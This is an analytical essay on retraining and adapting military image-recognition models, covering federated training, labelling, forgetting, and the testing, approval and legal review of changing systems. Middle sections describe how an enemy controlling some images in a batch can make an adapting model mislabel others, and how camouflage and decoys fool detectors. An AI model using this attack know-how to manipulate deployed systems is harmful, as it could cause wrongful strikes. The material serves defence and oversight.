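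Averaging the units' models works best when every unit sees a similar mix of images. Suppose the model has one adjustable number, w. A desert unit's error is w², and a snow unit's error is 9(w − 10)², because its results depend much more on w. The total error is lowest at w = 9, where it is 90. If each unit minimizes its own error, the desert unit returns 0 and the snow unit returns 10. With equal numbers of images, the server averages these to 5, where the total error is 250. Averaging after every small training step would lead to w = 9, but it takes many more rounds.

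Missing classes cause a worse problem. A unit that meets no tanks for a month has no images of them, so training steadily lowers the scores its copy of the model gives to "tank", and averaging the copies passes some of that drop on to every unit. Weighting each copy by its number of images also favours the units with the most images. If the desert unit has 9,000 images and the snow unit has 100, the snow unit's copy gets a weight of about 1%, so snow has little influence on the shared model, just as it would in ordinary training.

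Some of the problems that arise when units train a shared model on different data can be fixed. The server can give more weight to the unit with the highest error, as group DRO does for groups. Each unit can keep its own normalisation averages, since averages taken across desert and snow data fit neither. Units can also train the shared model as if all classes were equally common, then correct its scores for their own local proportions. The last remedy seems especially suitable for war, because units can share what they learn about how tanks look while each adjusts for how common tanks are in its area.

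Federated training doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of data sent by much. Suppose a unit has a link that carries 100 kilobits a second. Sending 10,000 images of one megabyte each would take about nine days. Sending a network with 25 million parameters, at four bytes each, would take a little over two hours in each direction, so 50 rounds of training would also take about nine days. Sending only the last layer, with 20,000 parameters, would take about six seconds each way, but that helps only if the earlier layers already represent the new objects.

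Armed forces seem to be at an early stage with these methods. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, writes that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield. *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers* reports on a NATO-backed company whose models can update on board a drone while protecting sensitive data. Federated training also requires someone to combine the results of such updates, and each unit needs correct labels.

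### Spending a small labelling budget

A unit that can label only a few images a day has to decide when to label as well as which images to label. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) study the question of timing for a model that adapts during use and occasionally receives a correct label from a person. The operator sets a labeling rate, such as one label for every five batches of images. The software must then decide which batches get a label without knowing how long the stream of images will last.

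For each batch, it counts the predictions with low entropy, meaning those that the model makes with high confidence. It requests a label if this count is high compared with recent batches. This may seem backwards, but a single correction to a model in complete confusion tends to produce an erratic update. The software also adjusts its standards to stay on budget:

adjusted rate = r + (r · t − u) / H

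Here t is the number of batches so far, u is the number of labels used, and H controls how quickly the software catches up. Suppose r is 0.2 and H is 100. After 100 batches, the plan allows 20 labels. If the software has used only 14, the adjusted rate rises to 0.26, so the software requests a label whenever a batch ranks in the top 26% of recent ones.

Within the chosen batch, the method picks the image on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing copy of the model. The model's answer for that image is still changing, so a label can influence the outcome. The most uncertain image is often a poor choice because it may be too ambiguous for the model to learn anything from it.

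The table shows average errors on ImageNet-C, with images in batches of 64 and the types of corruption presented one after another. ETA adapts without labels, using images the model classifies with high confidence. HILTTA is an earlier method that uses three labels per batch.

| Method | Labels per batch | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% |
| WISE-ATTA, labels evenly spaced | 0.5 | 54.9% |
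| WISE-ATTA, chosen timing | 0.5 | 54.2% |
| WISE-ATTA, every batch | 1 | 53.3% |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7% |

Having some labels mattered more than timing them well. On a set of sketches, going from no labels to one for every five batches cut a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. At that rate, a drone unit with 10,000 images a day would need about 31 labels a day, which one analyst could supply in a morning. The software used more of its labels early in the stream, when the model fitted the new conditions worst.

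At this low rate, Huzaifa and colleagues also tried updating the model only when a label arrived, and the average error rose from 55.7% to 55.8%. A force worried about models training on their own mistakes could therefore forbid nearly all unsupervised updates and lose very little accuracy, at least on data like these.

However, Huzaifa and colleagues found that these methods degrade sharply when labels arrive late, because the model has changed in the meantime. A mine-hunting vehicle can't ask a person for labels while submerged, so conventional retraining after each mission suits it better. The tests used photographs, sketches and other pictures of everyday things, not military images, and each batch had mainly one kind of shift. Labels barely helped a ResNet-50 on photographs selected because they fool standard networks, and it was still wrong about 98% of the time.

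Choosing confident batches is also risky for a model like the Air Force's missile detector, which was confident and wrong. It would make sense to divide the labels between a random sample and particular groups. The random sample measures the error rate, which deliberately chosen images can't do, but it will contain few images of rare groups. If 1% of images show rocket launchers, 200 random labels will include about two. With 200 labels and eight combinations of vehicle and terrain, a unit could label 25 images of each, provided it can find candidates from flight records or a map of embeddings. Numbers this small can matter. In the Dutch experiment on military vehicles, going from 8 to 24 real photographs per type raised the detector's score by 20 points.

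### What still slows updates down

Project AMMO did not solve the basic problems. In September 2025, two years after the successful exercise, a US request to developers stated that computer vision "rarely performs as intended" (UxSAI, *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems*, 2025). The request listed training data, limited computing power and sending models over the air as unsolved problems in maritime work.

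Secrecy rules delay training data even where communication links are good. Ukraine removes identifying details from its footage and releases it after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting, and British companies can't download the underlying data. These precautions are sensible, but they make the training data older. If the footage is a month old and retraining takes six days, the model is about five weeks out of date when it arrives, and faster training could remove only the last six days.

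Every new version also needs security checks and someone's approval. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, expects a major war to lower most of the barriers to military AI, but argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight rather than make deep cuts to them. A force can save time without testing less, for instance by preparing test images for the next likely theatre in advance.

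Retraining is also harder when a supplier holds the labelled images, because the armed force has to go back to that supplier for every update, at whatever price and speed it offers. Beck and Plumb complain of having to spend time "prying taxpayer-funded data" from suppliers' platforms, and they say they will favour companies that provide open access. A force can still become dependent on one supplier. By the time of its 2025 contract, the Navy considered only one company able to do the work. To switch suppliers, a force needs the images, the labels, the test sets and a record of how developers trained each version.

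The remaining obstacle is in the training itself. A model that learns new conditions can lose its ability in old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If developers retrain a Baltic mine detector only on images from the Strait of Hormuz, every step reduces the error on those images, and nothing in the calculation penalises a growing error on Baltic ones. One remedy is to include old images in the training:

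loss = ½ · L_new + ½ · L_old

With 200 new images and 5,000 old ones, equal weighting makes each new image count 25 times as much as an old one. The model may then memorise the new images, so developers need to stop training early or limit how far the parameters can move. If secrecy rules or a supplier prevent them from using the old images, they can instead penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most in the old conditions:

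loss = L_new + λ · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

The importance score F_i measures how much the old performance depended on parameter i, and λ sets how strongly to protect that performance. Retraining this way uses the old parameters and their importance scores instead of the old images, but it preserves old abilities less reliably than training on those images.

For models that detect sea mines, the simplest solution may be to keep one version for each sea and load the right one before a mission, since the crew knows where it is. This doesn't work for a drone over a front line, because snow can cover half its route in an afternoon.

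## Can an enemy exploit a model that adapts?

An enemy, unlike the weather, can look for the change that causes a detector to make the most errors, then switch to another once engineers have fixed the first. Methods that work against natural drift may therefore fail against deliberate deception. A model that learns from the test stream has a further weakness, because the enemy controls some of the data in that stream.

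### Stripes, nets and decoys

In June 2026 Russian forces were painting trucks in vivid stripes, after Ukraine stepped up an AI-assisted drone campaign against their supply vehicles. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that striped trucks no longer look like the classifier's training images. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until someone retrains the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. AI experts told Chapple the same in *Zebra Trucks*. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends on the drone's sensors and algorithms, and on whether it also has a thermal camera. People still fly these drones remotely, but the Texas lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) predicts that such tricks will become common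 as AI takes over more of the work.

An enemy crew can probably repaint a truck in a day, but Ukraine can't collect thousands of images to retrain its model until many painted trucks have passed its drones. Retraining could also create a new weakness. If every striped object in the new images is a military truck, the model may learn to identify trucks by their stripes, and the enemy can then paint stripes on something worthless.

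An opponent can also choose the proportions of classes. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) calculated which mix of ImageNet classes would cause the most errors within a set distance of the training mix. With no limit on that distance, the worst mix contains only the class the model recognises worst. Training for bad mixes cut the error on them by only about 2.5%. The weakest classes weren't reliably those with the fewest training images, so a force can't find its model's weak points just by counting images.

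Decoys change both the look of a class and its apparent frequency. Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 investigation, describes a Russian factory that builds hundreds of decoy drones alongside armed ones. The two look the same on radar, and unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine, according to the sources in Ukrinform's *AP*, a summary of the investigation. Ukraine uses decoys too. Forces News' *The art of deception* describes a Russian video of a drone homing in on a rocket launcher that was really a cheap inflatable. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that medium-quality decoys are good enough against weapons that recognise targets automatically, if troops support them with other deception.

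Such tricks can distort the estimates of class proportions described earlier. Suppose a sector contains 100 military vehicles and 900 other objects, and the detector again finds 90% of the vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects. The enemy can add decoys that the detector flags as often as real vehicles, or use nets that halve its hit rate.

| Situation | Alarms | Estimated military vehicles | Real vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right |
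|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 135 | 100 | 90 | 67% |
| 100 decoys | 225 | 200 | 90 | 40% |
| Nets | 90 | 47 | 45 | 50% |
| Nets and 50 decoys | 135 | 97 | 45 | 33% |

In the last row, the detector misses more than half of the vehicles, and two-thirds of its alarms are false. A headquarters that monitored only the totals would not notice, because the number of alarms is the same as before and the estimate is nearly right.

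A wrong estimate also affects uncovered vehicles. With the nets in place, the unit estimates that 4.7% of objects are military, when the true share is 10%. After correction for the estimated share, an uncovered vehicle with an original score of 0.80 has a 16% chance of being military, rather than the 31% it would have with the true share.

If decoys produce the same images as real launchers, no statistical method can estimate the proportion of each from the images alone. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) sets out the condition that such decoys break, which is that no class's distribution of inputs can be a weighted combination of the others'. The unit needs another source of information, such as a thermal camera or a closer look.

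### How one image can change the answer for another

An ordinary model classifies each image separately, so painting a truck can change only the answer for that truck. If a model recalculates its averages from each batch, or trains on the batch, each image can affect the answers for the others. The column of tanks described earlier had this effect by accident, but an outsider who controls a few images can deliberately try to change the answer for another image without altering that image.

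Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to measure this risk. In each batch of 200 ImageNet-C images, they picked one untouched image and a wrong label at random. Controlling ten other images, or 5% of the batch, made the model give that label in at least 92.8% of trials with each of the six adaptation methods tested. On the smaller CIFAR-10-C photographs, controlling ten images worked in only about a quarter of trials, but controlling 40 worked in 83% to 93%. Attacks can also aim to increase errors across all the untouched images. Controlling 20 images per ImageNet-C batch raised Tent's error on the untouched images from 45% to 75%.

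These attackers knew the model's parameters and could see the rest of the batch, which would normally take an insider. Su, Li and colleagues considered this unrealistic in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024). Their attacker knows the original model but not its current state, can't see other people's images, and sees the model's answers only for its own images. The table shows the error on other people's images from CIFAR-10-C under the most damaging of seven attacks on each method.

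| Method | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

The risk therefore depends heavily on the method. CoTTA and ROID, which average their changes slowly, were barely affected, while Tent became much worse than the model it started from. But CoTTA collapsed without any attacker when its batches were small, so resistance to attack doesn't guarantee stability.

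All these experiments altered image files. An enemy who paints trucks has much cruder control and usually learns nothing about the model's outputs except which trucks the drones hit. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, similarly judges that attacks needing free access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected systems. It adds that attacks developed on a more accessible model may still work on the real one, and that camouflage and deception require no break-in. However, the experiments may understate the danger in one respect, because the attacker controlled only a minority of the images in each batch, while a drone over enemy territory may film mostly things the enemy has placed there.

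### What the defences cost

One simple defence is to replace the batch average with the median, the middle value. The earlier network separates tanks, at about −1, from trucks, at about +1, with the dividing line at 0. If ten of the 200 values in a balanced batch are an extreme 24, the average rises from 0 to 1.2, and re-centring on it makes the network mistake about two-thirds of the trucks for tanks. The median rises only to about 0.2, and re-centring on that makes the network get about 6% of the trucks wrong.

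In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proved that a single bad value can move an average without limit, whereas the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as they form a majority. When an attacker controlled 20% of each CIFAR-10-C batch, using medians instead of averages cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 84% to 19%. When the attacker controlled 10% of each ImageNet-C batch, the rate fell from 98% to below 1%. Without an attack, using medians raised the error by 0.3 to 3 points.

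Re-centring on the median can defend against a malicious minority of inputs, but it could increase errors when most of the genuine inputs are of one type, as in a convoy. In the earlier column of 90% tanks, re-centring on the average made the network misclassify 34% of the tanks. Re-centring on the median would raise that to 44%, because the median lies even closer to the tanks.

Another defence limits how far the model can move. If d is the distance between the adapted parameters and the source model's, and R is the greatest distance allowed, the software can use

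θ_used = θ_source + min(1, R/d) · (θ_adapted − θ_source)

With R at 2 and d at 5, it keeps 40% of the change. The limit applies equally to an enemy's influence and to real snow, so a setting tight enough to stop the enemy also restricts adaptation to snow. Blending in the averages from training has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that giving these averages a weight of up to 0.6 did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C. Doing this and using only the training averages in some of the last layers reduced the attack's success by about 50%.

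Slow averaging limits how fast an attacker can shift the stored average, but not how far. If the average keeps 80% of its old value at each step, one bad batch has only a fifth of its full effect, but adapting to nine-tenths of a real change takes about 11 batches. A patient attacker can keep corrupting batches for that long. In Park and colleagues' tests, error with slow averaging was 22% when one batch was attacked and 29% when every batch was. Without slow averaging, the corresponding errors were 31% and 35%.

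Filtering out uncertain images gives limited protection because malicious images tended to receive confident predictions. In the same study, they made up 20% of images before filtering and at least 15% after. Combining defences worked better. When Su and colleagues added a filter to plain certainty training, error under the more damaging of their own two attacks fell from 74% to 46%. Adding altered copies of each image reduced it to 24%, and adding slow averaging reduced it to 20%. Randomly restoring some original parameters did not help further.

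A frozen copy of the source model can act as a check on the adapted one, and large disagreements between them can trigger a review or a rollback. This requires running two models, and in snow the frozen copy may be the wrong one. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested this on a difficult stream of changing image damage, without an attacker. Every method that used resets did worse than ROID without them, and a reset can do harm if it returns the model to a version that can't handle the current conditions. The paper proposes giving the source model less influence when it seems unreliable. In war, an enemy who can trigger rollbacks can also keep returning the model to a known state.

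Trusted reference data are harder to manipulate. A unit can store labelled images that the enemy never touched and reject any update that lowers accuracy on them. Overall accuracy is too coarse to detect an attack on a single image. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the attack changed the label the model gave the chosen image in more than 75% of trials while lowering accuracy on the other images by only about two points. Old desert images also can't show whether an update helps in snow, but a unit could photograph its own vehicles and empty ground in the snow behind its lines and use those images to measure the effect of the weather. The unit would know the correct labels for these images, although its vehicles differ from the enemy's.

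Human approval helps if the reviewer examines what an update does. Looking at the images that caused the update may reveal nothing, since Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C using 32 almost invisibly altered images per batch. Approval is also slow. A model that processes 10,000 images a day and updates after every 64 would need 156 decisions a day, so people can realistically approve only occasional, lasting changes.

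### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two papers offer mathematical guarantees under narrow conditions. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) proves that a shrinkage estimate, which pulls noisy averages towards a fixed point, remains more accurate than the plain average under adversarial perturbation. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers an opponent who reacts while the model learns. Its defence adds carefully shaped random noise to the updates. This did significantly better than undefended learning at estimating a list of 20 averages, a much simpler task than recognising tanks.

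Koziak and Guo (2026) tested a more practical defence, called SAFER, in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. SAFER makes four altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it, and compares the features of all five versions. It discards the version that agrees least with the others, and the model adapts using a weighted average of the predictions for the remaining four. The test images were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The attacker had no access to the model and prepared the attack images on a substitute model trained on similar data.

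| Model | Accuracy, no images altered | Accuracy, all images altered |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 80% | 38% |
| Frozen, with adversarial training | 58% | 58% |
| Tent | 85% | 28% |
| Tent with medians | 84% | 25% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 85% | 76% |
| Tent with SAFER | 85% | 80% |

Medians didn't help because no honest majority was left. Ordinary JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, provided most of SAFER's benefit with much less computing. SAFER needs about five times the computing of plain Tent, or three times with two copies, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about five points in parts of another dataset. It wouldn't necessarily help against stripes, which blurring doesn't remove.

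SAFER also collapsed when Koziak and Guo tried an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors of malicious inputs often fail too once the attacker knows how they work, so a convincing test must include such an attacker. A supplier's result against a fixed attack is weak evidence of how a system will perform in the second month of a war, when the enemy may have learned how its defence works.

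### Is a frozen model safer?

A frozen model is also exposed, because an opponent who finds a paint scheme that fools it can use that scheme against every drone with the same model until the next update. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection, since the frozen model in the table lost more than half its accuracy to an attacker who never had access to it. Tent did even worse, so constantly changing the parameters didn't hide the model's weaknesses. Adapting on unlabelled data is also unlikely to teach a model that a striped object is a truck.

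An enemy who disguises a tank mainly causes errors about that tank if the model is frozen, but if the model adapts, the disguise might cause errors about a bus in the same batch. This is a strong reason to freeze a model whose detections may lead to a strike, or at least to calculate its averages only from images the enemy can't influence.

A frozen model makes more errors than an adaptive one on days when nobody attacks. In Su and colleagues' test, the frozen model was wrong 44% of the time on damaged images, while the adaptive model with all the defences was wrong about 20% of the time even under attack. Even undefended Tent would make fewer errors on average than the frozen model unless attacks affected more than about 44% of the stream. But an opponent can save an attack for the morning of an offensive, when a low average error over the previous month doesn't help.

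Controlled retraining removes known weaknesses without letting each batch of data change the model, but the enemy can still stage what appears in its training images. The National Academies warn that an adversary could use such images to "drift" a model in a direction that suits them, and call this an inherent trade-off of retraining on operational data. They also suggest considering "battle reserve" models. A force could keep these models out of everyday use so that an enemy cannot study them before a war. It would still have to update them for new vehicles and seasons, without the field experience that reveals a model's faults.

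## How can a system that keeps changing be tested, approved and kept lawful?

A test result applies to one version of a model in one set of conditions. If it snows or the model is updated, the evidence people used to approve the system no longer matches what the unit is using. The dispute over adaptation is about which of these changes an armed force should accept.

Some argue that a model has to adapt to remain trustworthy. Domino Data Lab says faster retraining can make the Navy's mine detection more trustworthy. It sells the software for that retraining, but the argument doesn't depend on its commercial interest. Maven's desert-trained models failed in Ukraine because their surroundings were different, and leaving the models unchanged would not have helped.

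Opponents would freeze a model after testing and use it only in the conditions the tests covered, because every update invalidates part of the test evidence. Their best argument comes from the Department of Defense's testing guidebook, which says that small changes in input can alter a model's output, and that developers change configurations so quickly that testers struggle to generalise from any particular test. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that updates its own recognition model during a mission would have trouble meeting that standard.

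Freezing has practical advantages too. Crews learn a frozen model's faults and work around them. After a mistaken strike, investigators can rerun the same version on the stored image and see whether it repeats the mistake. If the model adapts, they need the version that was running at the time of the strike. Storing that version is easy for a method like NEO, which keeps one vector, but a full copy of a network with 25 million parameters takes about 100 megabytes.

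Restricting a model to the conditions it was tested in is much harder than freezing it. If it snows overnight and the drones' model hasn't been tested in snow, the drones should stay grounded, but a commander who expects an attack at dawn will probably fly them anyway. The commander would then have to choose between a frozen model and an adapted one, and nobody has tested either in that snow.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the AI that US national security agencies adopt to be both reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. A frozen model that has been tested extensively may be reliable in this sense but not robust. Letting it keep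 adapting may make it robust, but then no one may be able to show that it is reliable.

### What the official rules require

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to fall outside the original approval. Even a frozen model can therefore need the same review as a new algorithm if it is moved from a desert to a town.

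The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data, which rules out permanently freezing its software. Before a weapon enters service, the approving officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use. After the first operational tests, every further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features still work.

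That last requirement is narrow, because a weapon can keep a working abort command and still become worse at recognising tanks in snow. The directive sets no error rate or retesting interval, and it lets the officials decide what "substantially" means. It has no separate rule for a model that learns during use. The nearest provision requires separate tests for each new or revised "operating state" (a variable or vector describing the system's status) if the Pentagon's chief operational tester orders them. Under a literal reading, a model that updates after every batch enters a new state each time, but the term probably refers to modes such as searching and tracking.

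The directive exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover much of the software in this field. Maven's models and the Navy's mine-hunting vehicles both seem to be exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, still need testing but do not need the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons able to work fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine restricts them.

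The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, when a force is most likely to want a hurried update. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons and expected duration.

The guidebook goes further than the directive on learning systems by calling for continuous validation after they enter service, but it does not bind test teams. It also draws on a framework from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which separates tests of the model, the whole system, the people using it and its performance in operations. An update can pass the model tests and still cause problems for operators, for example if they have learned to discount an error that the new version no longer makes.

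NATO's 2021 principles similarly call for testing throughout a system's life, within well-defined uses, and for steps to reduce unintended bias. They leave the frequency and depth of testing to allies. The National Academies warn that an enemy could manipulate operational training data, so any retest also has to include a check of where the new images came from.

### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to set up a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables" deployment of the latest models within 30 days of public release. Holland & Knight is a law firm writing for defence contractors,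 who stand to gain contracts from the policy. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a stricter rule, under which the latest frontier models must reach users within 30 days. The difference matters because testers can still refuse a bad model if the schedule only makes quick deployment possible.

On either reading, the rule concerns models that companies release to the public, mainly large general-purpose ones. A detector for tanks or mines usually has no public release date, so the 30 days do not directly apply to it. But the pressure for speed extends beyond this rule. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that "speed wins" and that measures of deployment speed, reported at least monthly, will become benchmarks across the department. Like the Navy's Mean Time to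 Effect, these benchmarks reward speed without measuring accuracy.

In its strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) orders its components to maintain catalogues of their data and how to access it. Testers who need pictures of a rare group could then search other units' archives before anyone pays for new flights.

The June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. No revised version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available to outsiders. The order also requires standard testing methods for national security AI, and measures to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that sends updates straight to a drone would break that rule. A model that learns from the test stream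 might break it too, since researchers have changed such models' answers just by controlling some of the images in the stream.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the timetable and warned in a statement from his office against any revision that compresses testing. In a letter to Hegseth, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he added that an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose its bases in allied countries as a result. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the text already allows for new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Troops do have strong reasons to want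 them, but a unit can want a reliable detector without knowing how often the current version mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

Congress may settle part of this. The Senate's draft defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The House version is sparser, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes final passage of the new rules as uncertain. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office summarises a separate proposal for safeguards that include continuous monitoring after deployment.

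The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a document listing the training data and known failures. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. That is true of a drone's camera and chip, but much less so of a model that the Navy can retrain in six days. After retraining, a certificate from before the contract would describe a version no longer in use, so certification would also have to cover the supplier's process for testing later versions.

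### Approving a range of changes in advance

Officials can approve a set of future changes along with the model. American regulators already do this for medical devices, whose makers can get a plan for software changes approved in advance. Directive 3000.09 seems to allow the same approach, because the need for a new review depends on whether a change falls outside the scope of the old one.

Some kinds of adaptation are easy to test across their whole approved range. Suppose an approval lets a detector correct its scores for any military share between 1% and 50%, with a fixed alarm threshold. A higher assumed share lowers the original score needed to trigger an alarm, so hits and false alarms can rise but never fall. Testers therefore need to run the detector only at 1% and 50%, because its rates on the same test images at any share in between must lie between those two results. A bad estimate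 of the share can't push the rates outside that range, though snow can still change the rates at any given share.

Testers cannot use this shortcut with Tent, because it may adjust tens of thousands of numbers at once, and limiting how far they move does not limit errors. Testers would have to replay many labelled streams, including some with convoys and sudden snowfalls, and record the worst result. Their evidence would hold only for similar streams. A supplier can avoid the problem by submitting several fixed versions, say for desert, snow and night, with a rule for switching between them. Testers can then examine each version and the switching rule, including what the rule does when conditions overlap, as on a snowy night.

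### Retesting every update

The rarest group largely determines what a retest costs. Suppose testers want to show that a detector wrongly marks fewer than 1% of civilians carrying tools as armed. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance is 5% or less, a clean score supports a rate below p with 95% confidence. The number of cases needed is

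n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, this gives 299 cases. An approximation is 3/p, where p is the rate. If the model makes a mistake, testers need a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

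Testers have to choose the sample size in advance. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The cases must also be independent, so 299 frames of one farmer count as roughly one case, and they must come from the conditions in which the unit will use the model.

Good models often fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. The labels must also be more accurate than the model. If labellers are wrong about 1% of people, even a perfect model has only a 5% chance of finishing with no recorded errors. An error rate of 1% is not especially low either, since a detector that scans 10,000 such civilians would wrongly mark 100 of them.

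Retesting eight groups at the 1% level takes 2,392 labelled cases. At a minute each, that is 40 hours of work, which fits easily into 30 days. Collecting the images takes far longer. If a group makes up 1% of what drones record, finding 299 examples by random search takes about 30,000 images. Test sets prepared in advance avoid this delay, but a force has to refresh them, because developers who see the results gradually fit their models to the test.

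Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a supplier submits 20 versions with that error rate, each for a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Officials should therefore take earlier failures into account when a version passes.

Retesting can keep up with weekly retraining, but not with continuous adaptation. The model in the last section updated 156 times a day, so testing every version on just one group would require more than 46,000 labels a day.

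Testers can reduce labelling by running the old and new models on the same images. Suppose the models give different answers on 50 of 10,000 images. They are right or wrong together on the other 9,950, so the overall error rate can change by at most half a percentage point, and people need to label only the 50 to find the exact change. But if all 50 show civilians with tools, and the set contains 100 such images, the error rate for that group could have changed by 50 percentage points. Testers should therefore sort the disagreements by group before they rely on the small overall change.

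### Returning to the approved version

Software can also revert automatically to the approved version when a monitor raises an alarm. The guidebook includes one such design, runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted component takes over when a complex one malfunctions. This works well in an aircraft, where the trusted component might keep the wings level.

A recognition model rarely has such a dependable fallback, because its approved version may be unsuited to the conditions that triggered the alarm. Returning to the approved version makes more sense when the adaptation itself has gone wrong, for example when the model's predictions collapse.

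For a weapon, the safer fallback is to stop. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the commander's limits on time, area and environment to end the engagement or ask the operator. That suits an attack drone looking for trucks. A ship's defence against incoming missiles may have no time to ask, and the crew could die if it holds fire, so its designers need a fallback that lets it keep shooting. The same system might reasonably have different fallbacks for aircraft and for missiles.

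### When an update needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to any new weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of both new systems and modifications to existing ones.

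The article doesn't define "new", so it is hard to say how much change makes a weapon new again. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews extends them to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and to weapons modified after an earlier review. If this applied to every change in a model's parameters, each new batch of training images would require a legal review. A more workable test is whether the change affects something the earlier reviewers relied on, such as the targets, the surroundings, the human control or the expected error rates.

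| Change | Is the model different? | Is a new legal review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting scores within an approved range | Only its outputs | Probably not |
| Retraining on more pictures of the same vehicles | Yes | Probably not, if no group's error rate has risen |
| Adding "armed person" to a vehicle detector | Yes | Yes |
| Moving a weapon tested at sea into a harbour full of ferries | No | Probably |
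| Letting detections trigger fire without an operator | No | Yes |
| Learning from the test stream during attacks | Continually | Yes, before first use |

These are judgements, and government lawyers could reasonably disagree about the retraining and the harbour. In the last case, the version that will choose the targets doesn't exist yet, so the reviewers have to examine the learning process and the limits on it. If nobody can tell them how bad the model could become, they have no basis for concluding that its use would be lawful, and they should forbid learning during attacks.

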